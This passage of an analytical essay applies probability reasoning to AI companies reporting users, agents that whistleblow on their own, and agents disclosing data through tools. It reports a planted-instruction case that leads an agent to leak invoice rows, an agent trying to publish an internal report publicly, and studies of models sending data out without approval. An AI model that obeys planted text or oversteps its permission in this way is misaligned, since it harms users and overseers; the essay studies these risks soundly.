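That argument became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it. A few days earlier, Judge Jacqueline Corley had refused to keep the conversations sealed, allowing only small redactions. OpenAI had cited privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on electronic communications as reasons for sealing them, but the judge noted that neither the Canadian police nor the province's government bodies had asked for secrecy (IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026)).

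### Why a good detector mostly flags harmless people

The difficulty of these decisions comes largely from the base rate. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. All the numbers in this calculation are invented. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 100,000 other people, which is only 0.1% of them. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.001, or 900, far higher than that of any signal in the earlier examples. But the starting p is one in a million, so a flag raises it only to

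90/100,090 ≈ 0.09%.

Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they escalate 90% of the planners' cases and 0.9% of the others', which gives a likelihood ratio of 100.

| Stage | People planning violence | Others | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 81 | 900 | 8.3% |

If the company reports everyone the reviewers pass on, the police will contact 11 people who plan no violence for every one who does. The company will also miss 19 people who are planning violence, ten because the detector doesn't flag them and nine because the reviewers don't pass them on. At ten minutes per conversation, the review takes nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for eight people.

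A second review with a ratio of 100 would raise p from 8.3% to 90%, but only if its evidence were independent of the first review's. A dozen employees who read the same conversation may add little to what one careful reader found.

The police can often get independent evidence, such as a record of earlier calls to the person's home or of a firearm there. If such a record has a likelihood ratio of 10, finding it raises p from 8.3% to 47%. But the company usually can't have the police check without naming the person, and it can't take the name back if they find nothing. This is dependent learning in Fisher and Hanemann's sense.

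### What would justify a report at 8%

When p is 8.3%, the odds are 81 to 900, so a report is worthwhile if S is more than about 11 times C.

This test can be hard to pass even when lives are at stake, because some people who plan violence never act, and some attacks happen even after a report. The table shows how much worse an attack must be than a wrongful report for reporting to be justified at this p.

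| Share of planners who would attack | Share of those attacks a report would stop | An attack must be worse than a wrongful report by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 22 |
| 100% | 10% | 111 |
| 10% | 50% | 222 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,111 |

Many people would accept 1,111 wrongful reports to prevent one killing if each led only to a short, polite visit. But Van Dort warns that the arrival of police can startle people and escalate into serious harm. If one wrongful report in 1,000 ended in a death, the 900 wrongful reports would cause 0.9 deaths on average. In the bottom row, the 81 justified reports would prevent 0.81 attacks, so reporting would cause more deaths than it prevented if each attack killed one person. If each attack killed eight, reporting would prevent about 6.5 deaths.

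A reporting policy also affects people who are never reported. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) suggests that users who don't know the criteria may say less, even when they need help. Its evidence comes from government surveillance. For example, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden's revelations. In the invented example, if one user in 1,000 stopped mentioning dangerous thoughts, 100,000 people would be affected, or 111 for each wrongful report. Most of them would have been harmless, but some might have taken a suggestion to get help.

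People planning violence can also change their behavior in response to the policy. If half of them stop discussing their plans with the chatbot, reviewers will forward about 40 planners and still 900 others. That lowers p to 4.3% and doubles the S needed to justify a report.

In September 2026, according to Cheon and colleagues, a woman in Florida wrote to Anthropic's Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's monitoring detected the messages, employees reviewed them, and the company reported her to the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. We can't tell from the arrest whether she would have attacked anyone. If she would not have, the charge is part of C.

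Cheon and colleagues propose that a court separately review any attempt to punish someone for the referred conversation itself. Police could still use the conversation to prevent an attack, and prosecutors could use it as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules. The proposal is meant to protect the people reported, but by reducing C it would also lower the threshold and so justify more reports. If it halved C, S would need to be only about 5.6 times the original C to justify a report at a p of 8.3%.

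### Requiring a target, means and timing

A company can reduce wrongful reports by reporting people only when their conversations identify whom they will attack, how and when. Suppose 18 of the 90 flagged planners and 10 of the 100,000 other flagged people discuss all three. The next table compares this rule with reporting everyone the reviewers refer.

| Rule | Planners reported | Planners missed | Others reported | p among those reported |
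|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing all required | 18 | 82 | 10 | 64% |
| Reviewers' overall judgment | 81 | 19 | 900 | 8.3% |
| Added by the looser rule | 63 | 63 fewer | 890 | 6.6% |

The looser rule cuts missed planners by about three quarters and multiplies wrongful reports by 90. The bottom row is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to loosen its rule, because the company would report the first 28 people either way. Among the additional people, p is 6.6%, so S must be at least 14 times C, rather than 11 times, to justify the change. If S is 12 times C, reporting everyone the reviewers pass on is better than reporting nobody, but keeping the strict rule is better than either.

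According to O'Leary, OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account, so the new criteria would have caught one known attacker, but it's unclear how many harmless people they would also catch. OpenAI can't easily find out, because it seldom learns what the people it reports would have done otherwise, or what the people it doesn't report go on to do.

Cheon and colleagues propose a rule that falls between the two in the table. A company would normally report only an imminent threat to an identifiable person, place or group. It could make an exception when the conversation contained concrete evidence of means and preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, and a human reviewer had confirmed that the user intended to attack and could realistically do so. The exception relies on evidence that is probably rare among harmless users, rather than on details that someone planning an attack may never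 mention. But reviewers still have to recognize fiction, since a novelist may describe a target, a weapon and a date in one paragraph.

The value of waiting also justifies the imminence requirement. If an attack is months away, a company that stays silent can watch for more evidence and still report in time. This justification depends on the company continuing to receive evidence.

### What a ban does to the evidence

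Closing an account stops the person from using it to plan an attack, but it also stops the company from learning anything more from it. If the company bans the user at a p of 8.3% and doesn't report them, p will stay there unless evidence arrives from elsewhere, so a decision to wait before reporting becomes, in practice, a decision not to report.

Suppose S is four times C, so the threshold for a report is 20%. Reporting all 981 people whom the reviewers passed on would lose more than it gained:

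81 × 4C − 900C = −576C.

Suppose instead that the company keeps the accounts open for a month and watches for a further warning sign, which 60% of the planners show and 2% of the others. The sign raises p from 8.3% to 73%. The company would report about 49 planners and 18 others, for a gain of about 176C, which it would give up if it banned the accounts immediately without a report.

Watching has drawbacks too. An attack could happen during the month, and the chatbot might help prepare it. The company would also be reading the conversations of 900 people who aren't planning an attack. It could reduce the danger by keeping the account open but blocking the subjects that worry it. If even that is too risky, it should treat the ban as its last good opportunity to decide whether to report the person.

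A banned user may also open a second account. If the company doesn't recognize them, its p falls from 8.3% back to one in a million, which lowers the odds by a factor of about 90,000. The user has also learned from the ban that somebody was watching, so they may write more carefully. OpenAI promised in O'Leary's letter to get better at recognizing people who return, and to concentrate on the most dangerous.

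A company that loosens its criteria for reporting can use the records of closed accounts to apply the new criteria to old cases. In the invented example, this means rereading 981 conversations, less than 1% of the 100,090 that the reviewers first examined. O'Leary wrote that work on new criteria began "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the attack. In the letter, OpenAI promises to apply what it has learned to future cases but doesn't mention reviewing earlier bans.

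### The duty to protect since Tarasoff

US law mostly leaves the decision to the company. The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits providers from giving customers' communications to the government, but permits disclosure when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the act applies directly to chatbot companies. Canadian privacy law also allows disclosure in an emergency but doesn't require it. According to Van Dort, OpenAI did not break Canadian law by staying silent, and would not have broken US law either.

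Psychotherapists have a stricter duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A California statute on this duty now refers to a patient who has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. It doesn't mention imminence, although a separate California rule on when therapists may disclose information does.

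Cheon and colleagues describe the legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal that AI companies have a narrow duty of this kind, which courts would apply case by case. People tell both therapists and chatbots about dangerous thoughts. But a chatbot company has no professional duty of confidentiality, and software usually reads the conversations before any person does.

Therapists and chatbot companies also face different base rates. Suppose one therapy patient in 1,000 is planning violence, but only one chatbot user in a million is, and a stated threat has a likelihood ratio of 900 in both settings. After a threat, the probability that the person is planning violence is 47% for the patient and 0.09% for the chatbot user. If both the therapist and the company had to act on serious threats, the company would therefore make far more wrongful reports. The therapist also has more ways to reduce the uncertainty,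 such as asking the patient about the threat at the next session.

OpenAI makes the same argument, that it had no duty to warn, in the suit over the Florida State University shooting (Law360). The New Hampshire ruling against Docusearch does not settle the question, because it concerns the care a broker must take before selling information. A company can owe that kind of care without having to report its customers.

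Liability also changes what a company weighs. If it can be sued for staying silent but not for a wrongful report, C drops out of its calculation, its threshold falls to zero, and it has a reason to report all 100,090 flagged people. If it can't be sued for silence either, it has little legal reason to count S. A duty to protect works best if the company is also liable for careless reports.

### Proposals for mandatory reporting

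Van Dort wants lawmakers to require reports of serious threats, using the US rules on child sexual abuse material as a model. Providers that gain actual knowledge of such material must report it to a national center, which forwards reports to the police. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. Under the proposal, a similar center would receive reports of threats, and independent experts would decide which ones should go to the police.

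Having experts at a center review companies' reports before the police receive them would make mistakes easier to contain. An expert who dismisses a report can prevent a police visit, though the center will already have the person's conversation. The experts would be most useful if they could consult records that the company lacks, since otherwise they would only be rereading the same text. A center could also apply the same threshold to reports from every company.

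The comparison with child abuse material has limits. Possessing that material is itself a crime, so a reviewer who recognizes it can be nearly certain of a crime. A threat is evidence about what someone may do later, and p can remain low even when everyone reads the threat correctly. Even the existing system has problems with the quality of reports and overloads the police, according to a study that Cheon and colleagues cite. The law also doesn't require providers to search for the material. If a law on threats didn't require searching either, a company could avoid the duty to report by looking less carefully.

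Other jurisdictions have gone further. Van Dort notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to promptly inform the authorities of content suggesting a serious threat to life or safety. In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission (Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026)). It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and establish crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). One advocate said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details are worked out. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

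### What AI companies say they will report

Until the law is clearer, users have to rely on what companies publish. Cheon and colleagues compared 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI with conditions drawn mainly from US laws on medical confidentiality and private communications. They treat some conditions as essential, including serious physical danger, a decision by a human, and disclosing only the necessary information. They would let a company relax the requirements of imminence and an identifiable target under a narrow exception announced beforehand.

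OpenAI was the only company that limited reports to imminent physical danger and said that trained people review cases first. It repeated in its April 2026 safety notice that a user need not state a target, means or timing. Anthropic's policy covers serious harm to people or property. None of the six companies required an identifiable target, stated which facts lead to a report, or promised to tell users after reporting them.

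Even OpenAI's limit is uncertain. Its privacy policy allows broader sharing with governments, for instance to protect the company's property, and no document specifies which text takes priority. The study credits OpenAI with the narrower rule because the study's method gives precedence to provisions written specifically about reports. Three of the study's authors made the 48 judgments and agreed unanimously on 41. The study covers published rules, so it can't show how companies decide actual cases.

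Publishing the criteria would help harmless users avoid a misunderstanding, but it would also help people planning harm avoid detection. Cheon and colleagues suggest that companies disclose which facts matter, such as a target or preparations, but not how the detection software works. This is a reasonable compromise because an attacker who leaves those facts out also gets less help from the chatbot.

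A company can also alert someone other than the police. OpenAI lets users name a trusted contact, whom it may notify if the user appears to be in serious danger of harming themselves. People review each case first, and the notification includes no chat details. The alert can't be taken back, but C is likely to be much smaller than for a police report, so a lower p can justify the alert. This option is much less useful when the danger is to someone else, because the contact may be the intended victim.

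### AI agents that report on their own

In the cases above, software flagged a conversation and people decided whether to report it. An AI agent with an email account could do both itself. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Agrawal and colleagues of language models that do this. The study counts a model as whistleblowing if it tries to send information outside the conversation, whether to an internal compliance team, a government agency or the media, without the user's instruction or approval. Agrawal and colleagues built a dataset called WhistleBench to measure how likely different models are to whistleblow.

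Their definition of an attempt includes both emailing an official and saving incriminating messages in an unapproved part of the file system. The owner can delete a saved file before anyone else sees it but can't take back an email that an official has read, so a single rate that combines the two is hard to compare with any one threshold. A high rate also wouldn't show by itself that a model reports too readily, since that depends on how often its suspicions are correct.

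Slavkovik and colleagues argue that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing, but only under explicit rules. Agents process more data than people can monitor, and users know far less than companies do about what happens to their data. For example, websites have been found to collect personal data even when visitors refused consent. Software that handled the consent forms could detect this and alert the company, then, if nothing changed, an auditor and eventually the regulator. They acknowledge that this is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing.

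Their proposal treats reports about the company that makes or deploys an agent differently from reports about its user. A report about the company counts as protected whistleblowing only if it goes through an authorized channel, makes a serious allegation, and is consistent with the reliable evidence. The agent must normally report to internal compliance first, and can go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases. They treat reports about users as possible exceptions to confidentiality rather than as whistleblowing, to avoid what they call "random snitching".

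Two of the paper's examples show why the probability of wrongdoing isn't enough to decide such an exception. One is a smart speaker that records people plotting a terrorist attack, and the other is a smart home that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. The probability that the smoke is marijuana might be 98%. But if a correct report prevented only a hundredth of the harm that a wrongful one would do, the threshold for reporting would be 99%, and the home shouldn't call the police. The terrorist plot could justify a report at a much lower probability. Slavkovik and colleagues nevertheless favor very strong privacy in the home, and say that governments need to decide what such devices may report.

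Requiring a report to be consistent with the evidence rules out claims that reliable evidence contradicts. It doesn't set a minimum p, and a mistaken suspicion can be consistent with the few documents an agent has seen. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks with company records, and 100 of the tasks involve serious wrongdoing. The agents report 90 of these and wrongly report one in 10,000 of the others, or about 1,000. The chance that a report is correct is 90/1,090, or about 8%, which is similar to the result in the chatbot example after a human review.

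A human employee with the same suspicion could ask a colleague, wait a few weeks or check for an innocent explanation, but an agent may have only the files for its current task. Someone who knows that the agent reports wrongdoing can also plant false documents to incriminate a rival. If people planted such documents in another 1,000 tasks and the agents reported every case, only about 4% of the reports would be correct. Slavkovik and colleagues recognize both problems, and their design includes verification and protection against false reports.

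Starting with an internal report reduces C, the harm done by a wrongful report, because fewer people learn of an accusation that may be wrong. If a correct internal report prevents 20 times the harm that a wrongful one does, reporting internally is justified when the chance of wrongdoing is above about 5%, so an 8% chance is enough. If a compliance officer then finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, that chance rises to about 90%, which could justify telling a regulator.

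This route works badly when the compliance officer is involved in the wrongdoing, since an internal report may prompt that person to destroy the evidence, making even the cautious first step irreversible. The proposal allows an agent to go higher when the internal channel fails, but the agent may not discover the failure until the records are gone. Letting it go outside the company sooner would reduce this risk but expose more innocent people to accusations. Slavkovik and colleagues also point out that liability for a machine's wrongful report is still legally unsettled.

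## Agents that send, share or publish data through tools

An AI agent with access to email, files, payments or a code repository can disclose information that nobody asked for partway through a longer task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and email is a permitted tool, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

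### Several intents in doubt at once

The user and the auditor in this example both mean well, and the harmful party is whoever planted the instructions. An agent that uses tools therefore has to consider at least three intents: the user's, the recipient's, and that of anyone whose text it reads. Suppose that in the running example each of the three has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, and that any one of them is enough to cause the full harm. Then

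p = 1 − 0.995³ ≈ 1.49%.

Each chance is below the 1% threshold, but together they exceed it, and sending loses about 0.49 on average. The three chances aren't always independent. If the planted text also supplied the recipient's address, its author and the recipient are probably the same person, and the agent should count that risk once.

A disclosure can also go wrong when nobody means harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists overeager help and honest mistakes as reasons for dangerous actions by its coding agent, alongside planted instructions and an agent pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated permission check stopped it. An agent can include such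 errors when it estimates the probability that a disclosure will go wrong.

The agent often has little evidence about any of this. It may never exchange a message with the recipient, and the user may have given a single instruction hours earlier. Without answers to judge, a sequential test cannot update p, which stays near the base rate. The agent has documents, but a harmful person may have written them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes attacks that change the apparent context so that a harmful action looks appropriate. A justification in such a document is therefore no better evidence than a requester's unverified statement of purpose.

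Anthropic's permission check reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because documents and the agent's own explanations might lead it to approve something dangerous. As a result, it can't verify whether the agent found a detail in a document or made it up. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted text failed against three Claude models running with this check and a separate scan for planted instructions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check, 5.83% succeeded. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to the current ones.

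### Whether a flow of data fits its setting

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately, not on whether it stays secret. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which someone gave the information. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the theory to AI agents and describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which sharing is allowed. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a postal address can appropriately include it in a delivery order, but that permission doesn't justify including it in a question to product support.

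This helps an agent that has no conversation to learn from, since it can often identify these five features from the task. The agent can also use them to detect a breach when the recipient is harmless. The auditor probably wouldn't misuse the raw invoices, but sending the rows breaks the user's condition of "totals only". The theory doesn't cover how much damage a breach does, so an agent that doubts whether a flow is appropriate still has to estimate B and H.

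### Judging a flow when the context is ambiguous

Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, tested how language models judge the sharing of information when the description leaves something out. In one case, an insurance agent's assistant has to send a client's insurance details to a coworker on Slack. Yi and colleagues explain that this is appropriate if the coworker is handling the client during the agent's leave, but not if the coworker is a friend who wants to gossip. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the message on the assumption that the company had its usual security rules in place.

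The researchers started from two existing test sets, PrivacyLens with 493 cases and ConfAIde with 270. Sharing was inappropriate in every case, so a model could get a perfect score by always refusing. The researchers added a counterpart to each case in which sharing was appropriate, doubling the sets to 986 and 540, and had three models answer yes or no.

On the larger set, with a neutral prompt, 85.6% to 92.2% of the flows the models approved were appropriate (precision), but the models approved only 62.7% to 75.7% of all appropriate flows (recall). A reminder to consider privacy norms made them more cautious, sometimes with very little gain in precision. On the smaller set, the reminder cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recall from 75.2% to 33.0% and raised its precision from 99% to 100%.

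These precision figures depend on half the cases being inappropriate, a far higher share than most agents will encounter. Gemini's figures on the larger set imply that it approved 69% of the appropriate flows and about 10.8% of the inappropriate ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 0.16. If those rates held in the running example, approval would lower p from 2% to 0.32%, and sending whatever Gemini approved would gain about 4,630 units over 10,000 cases. With the privacy reminder, the gain would be only about 3,210 units, because the extra refusals would lose more in benefits than they would prevent in harm.

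To find out what information would help, Yi and colleagues had the models explain their answers and looked for unstated assumptions in the explanations. They found nine kinds, including whether the person had consented, what the purpose was, and whether the recipient was authorized. They then had a model add to each case a detail that settled one of these points, a method they call Camber. For comparison, they also added neutral details, and relevant details chosen without using the nine kinds. The table gives Gemini's scores on the larger set. Each score combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect.

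| Added detail | Neutral prompt | With the privacy reminder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 56 |
| Neutral | 77 | 60 |
| Relevant, chosen without the nine kinds | 89 | 73 |
| Settles one of the nine assumptions (average) | 91 | 80 |
| Settles whether the person consented | 95 | 88 |

Across the models, the method raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. It also made the answers depend less on the wording of the prompt.

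These gains are probably larger than a real agent would get from asking. The model that wrote the added details had the right answer and wrote them to support it, whereas a real user may be mistaken or vague. The study also assumes nobody is trying to deceive the agent. An attacker who planted a note saying the client had consented would use the most persuasive detail in the table. Settling the assumption a model had mentioned helped no more than settling a different one, so a model's explanation is a poor guide to which question it should ask.

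Test sets of this kind also need reliable labels. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticizes labels written by language models, including one that marked an applicant's anxiety scores as necessary to share with an admissions committee.

### Making an act easier to undo

An agent that can't lower p may be able to lower H by changing how it discloses the data. Suppose it shares a link that it can revoke, and revoking the link stops 90% of the misuse. H then falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises from 1% to 1/10.9, or about 9%. Sending at p = 2% is now worth

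0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 9.9 = 0.782,

instead of −1.0. The agent has learned nothing more about anyone's intent.

A revocable link doesn't protect data that the recipient can copy immediately. A bank account number takes seconds to write down, and software can download a large file as soon as the link arrives. The agent also has to notice the misuse in time. If 60% of harmful recipients copy the data immediately and the agent stops 90% of the rest, it prevents only 36% of the misuse.

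| Form of disclosure | B | H | Threshold | Value at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 1 | 99 | 1.0% | −1.00 |
| Link that stops 90% of misuse | 1 | 9.9 | 9.2% | +0.78 |
| The same link, but 60% copy the data at once | 1 | 63.4 | 1.6% | −0.29 |
| Narrower data, with no link | 0.6 | 5 | 10.7% | +0.49 |

To make sending worthwhile at p = 2%, a link has to prevent just over half of the misuse. A link that expires after a week does even less against the intended recipient, who has a week to copy the file. The expiry mainly protects against someone who breaks into the recipient's mailbox after that week.

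Sending less data, such as totals without the invoice rows, limits disclosure even if nobody notices a problem afterwards. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that an agent should work out how much information a message needs to serve its purpose. A stricter approach is to limit what the agent can read. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes an earlier system, AirGapAgent, that does this. In the auditor example, an agent with access only to the totals could not have sent the rows, whatever instructions the supplier's note contained.

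A delay before sending also avoids the copying problem, because the agent can still cancel the message before anyone reads it. If the user cancels 90% of the wrong messages during a ten-minute delay, H falls to 9.9, as with the link. But a delay doesn't help if the agent works while the user is asleep. Saving a draft is safer in that case, because the message doesn't go out until a person sends it.

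Some systems build these precautions into the agent's tools. In *CoAgent* (2026), before a tool carries out an action, it saves whatever it would need to reverse it, such as a copy of a database before deleting it. The paper treats external email and payments as irreversible even with preparation, so the system holds them back until the agents ahead in the queue have committed their work. *Cordon* (2026) adds a boundary around a whole task, where the system can examine the combined result, rather than each action separately, before it discloses data or does anything else irreversible.

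The risk also depends on where the data goes. Sending code to a private repository may be routine, but anyone can copy it from a public one. Anthropic says its permission check now looks up whether a repository is public before the agent sends anything there.

### Asking a person to confirm

Many agents ask a person to approve an action before they carry it out. This is a test like any other, with its own error rates and a loss c from the interruption. If the agent sends whatever the person approves, the expected value is

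(1 − p) × (share of harmless actions approved) × B − p × (share of harmful actions approved) × H − c.

Hossain and colleagues measured both shares in a study with 80 volunteers, who each decided on six harmless and six harmful requests. The volunteers saw one of four screens: a short description, the exact details of the action, a full log with the user's original instructions, or the log's facts arranged around a summary of the consequences. In the auditor example, the summary is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The last column shows the results applied to the running example at p = 2%, before subtracting c.

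| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Value at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | −0.19 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | +0.02 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | +0.21 |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | +0.36 |

When the person sees only a short description, the agent would do better to refuse than to rely on their approval. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether the summary works better than the full log. The adjusted difference favored the summary by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people using either the summary or the full log approved 7 of 30.

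The summary also has to be accurate. The system that produces it records which files the agent used to make each new file, so it can trace sensitive data even after the agent copies it to a file with a different name. In a separate test without volunteers, the system detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no useful summary of the rest.

### Approvals given without reading

People in ordinary use may read less carefully than these volunteers, half of whose requests were harmful. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company also tested the agent with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's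 automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

In the running example, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions is not worth relying on, because sending would lose 0.73 on average even if that reviewer approved every harmless action. The automated check would gain about 0.76 if it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic found for an earlier version on its own employees' work. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product beats manual review, and the testers' own data was not at risk. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

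*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from an action. Agents could then save their strongest warnings for actions that nobody can undo.

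*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared standing rules, which a user can set once after proper thought, with approving each action separately. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who set rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under these rules, participants had approved 133 when asked.

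### When to ask for confirmation

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate when a user should check an agent's work during a multi-step task. If the user finds a mistake, they look back for the first wrong step, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Frequent checks take time, but a mistake takes longer to repair when the user finds it many steps later. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

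For each possible next check, the model adds up

- the time to confirm the current result
- the expected time to find and correct a mistake and redo the later steps
- the expected time for the rest of the task.

The method works backwards from the last step and picks the checks that minimize the total. In an example with five steps, the chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. A user who has confirmed the first step should check again after the second and third, and then only at the end.

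The researchers compared this schedule with a single check at the end, using 48 participants and simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early, but took 4.5% longer when the mistake came late.

The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. That assumption fails when a step sends an email, because a check at the end of the task comes too late for the user to undo the disclosure. Sending is also often one of the last steps, where the study found that extra checks took more time than they saved. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible actions to future work, and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

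For a disclosure, that check belongs just before the agent sends the data. At p = 2%, a check that reveals any problem is worth 0.98 minus the loss from the interruption. The agent can still use the time-saving schedule for the reversible steps, which also gives the user fewer requests to read before the most important one.

### Letting software decide permissions

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to predict whether a user would allow an agent to share a piece of data. They asked 203 people to train an imaginary assistant by choosing what it could share with various tools. Their system then based its predictions on each person's earlier choices and those of similar people.

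The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only its most confident predictions, but these covered 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. With no record of a person's choices, its accuracy was 66.9%, and choices from one to four earlier tasks added 10.8 percentage points.

Across all requests, the system granted 15.2% of those that users would have refused. These errors made up 7.2% of the permissions it granted. Acting on every grant is worthwhile only if an unwanted disclosure does less than about 13 times as much harm as a wanted one does good. In the running example, the harm is 99 times the benefit, so the agent should not act on these predictions alone.

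The system also predicts what users would choose, which may not be safe because even a perfect prediction would repeat their mistakes. Participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they believed the task needed it, and about 37.5% of the time when they recognized that it didn't. But prompting a model with general privacy norms fails to capture what individual users want, according to Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026).

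Anthropic's automated check assesses whether an action is dangerous and whether the user consented to it, rather than predicting preferences. A quick filter examines each risky action, and a slower review reconsiders whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

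Anthropic puts the most serious disclosures, such as sending secrets outside, in a category that the check should never approve, even if the user seems to have consented. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

### Checking a memory before acting on it

An agent that works for someone over months also relies on stored facts, which may be out of date. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that saved a shipping address 60 days ago. The agent can send routine documents to that address without checking it, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check based on reliability alone.

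Suppose there is a 2% chance that the address is wrong, not shipping loses 1, and the agent can make a check that is right 90% of the time for a loss of 0.1. By the formula in the paper, the agent should

- ship without checking if a wrong delivery would lose less than 12
- check first if it would lose between 12 and 392
- decline without checking if it would lose more than 392.

Above 392, even a reassuring result leaves too much risk to justify the check. A more reliable check would raise that limit.

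The researchers built this reasoning into a gate called AMV-Guard. It lists the facts that an action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and checks a fact only if the result could change what the agent does. They tested it on 640 simulated tasks, three times each. It reduced the cost of checking by 33.9% compared with a fixed checking policy that had the same information. Both policies allowed every safe action and stopped every harmful one that the gate could evaluate. About 7% of all tasks still ended in harm because the agent had misunderstood the task before its plan reached the gate.

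Looking only one check ahead was a serious weakness here too. In a test on development data, the gate allowed 17% of safe actions when it evaluated only single checks and 100% when it could also evaluate pairs.

The gate did less well in a second environment, AppWorld, where the researchers used only its central decision rule. Checking costs were 21.3% lower than under the fixed policy, but the agent completed 28.0% of tasks instead of 30.5%, and 7.9% of the cases the gate could evaluate ended in a harmful action. The full gate also depends on listing the right facts. If it doesn't list the fact that a message relies on a remembered address, it won't check that address, however much damage a wrong delivery would do.

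## Checking whether a disclosure rule works

A disclosure rule depends on estimates of base rates and likelihood ratios. If those estimates are wrong, an agent that applies the rule perfectly will still choose badly. Detecting this requires comparing the agent's decisions with what requesters actually intended.

### What to measure

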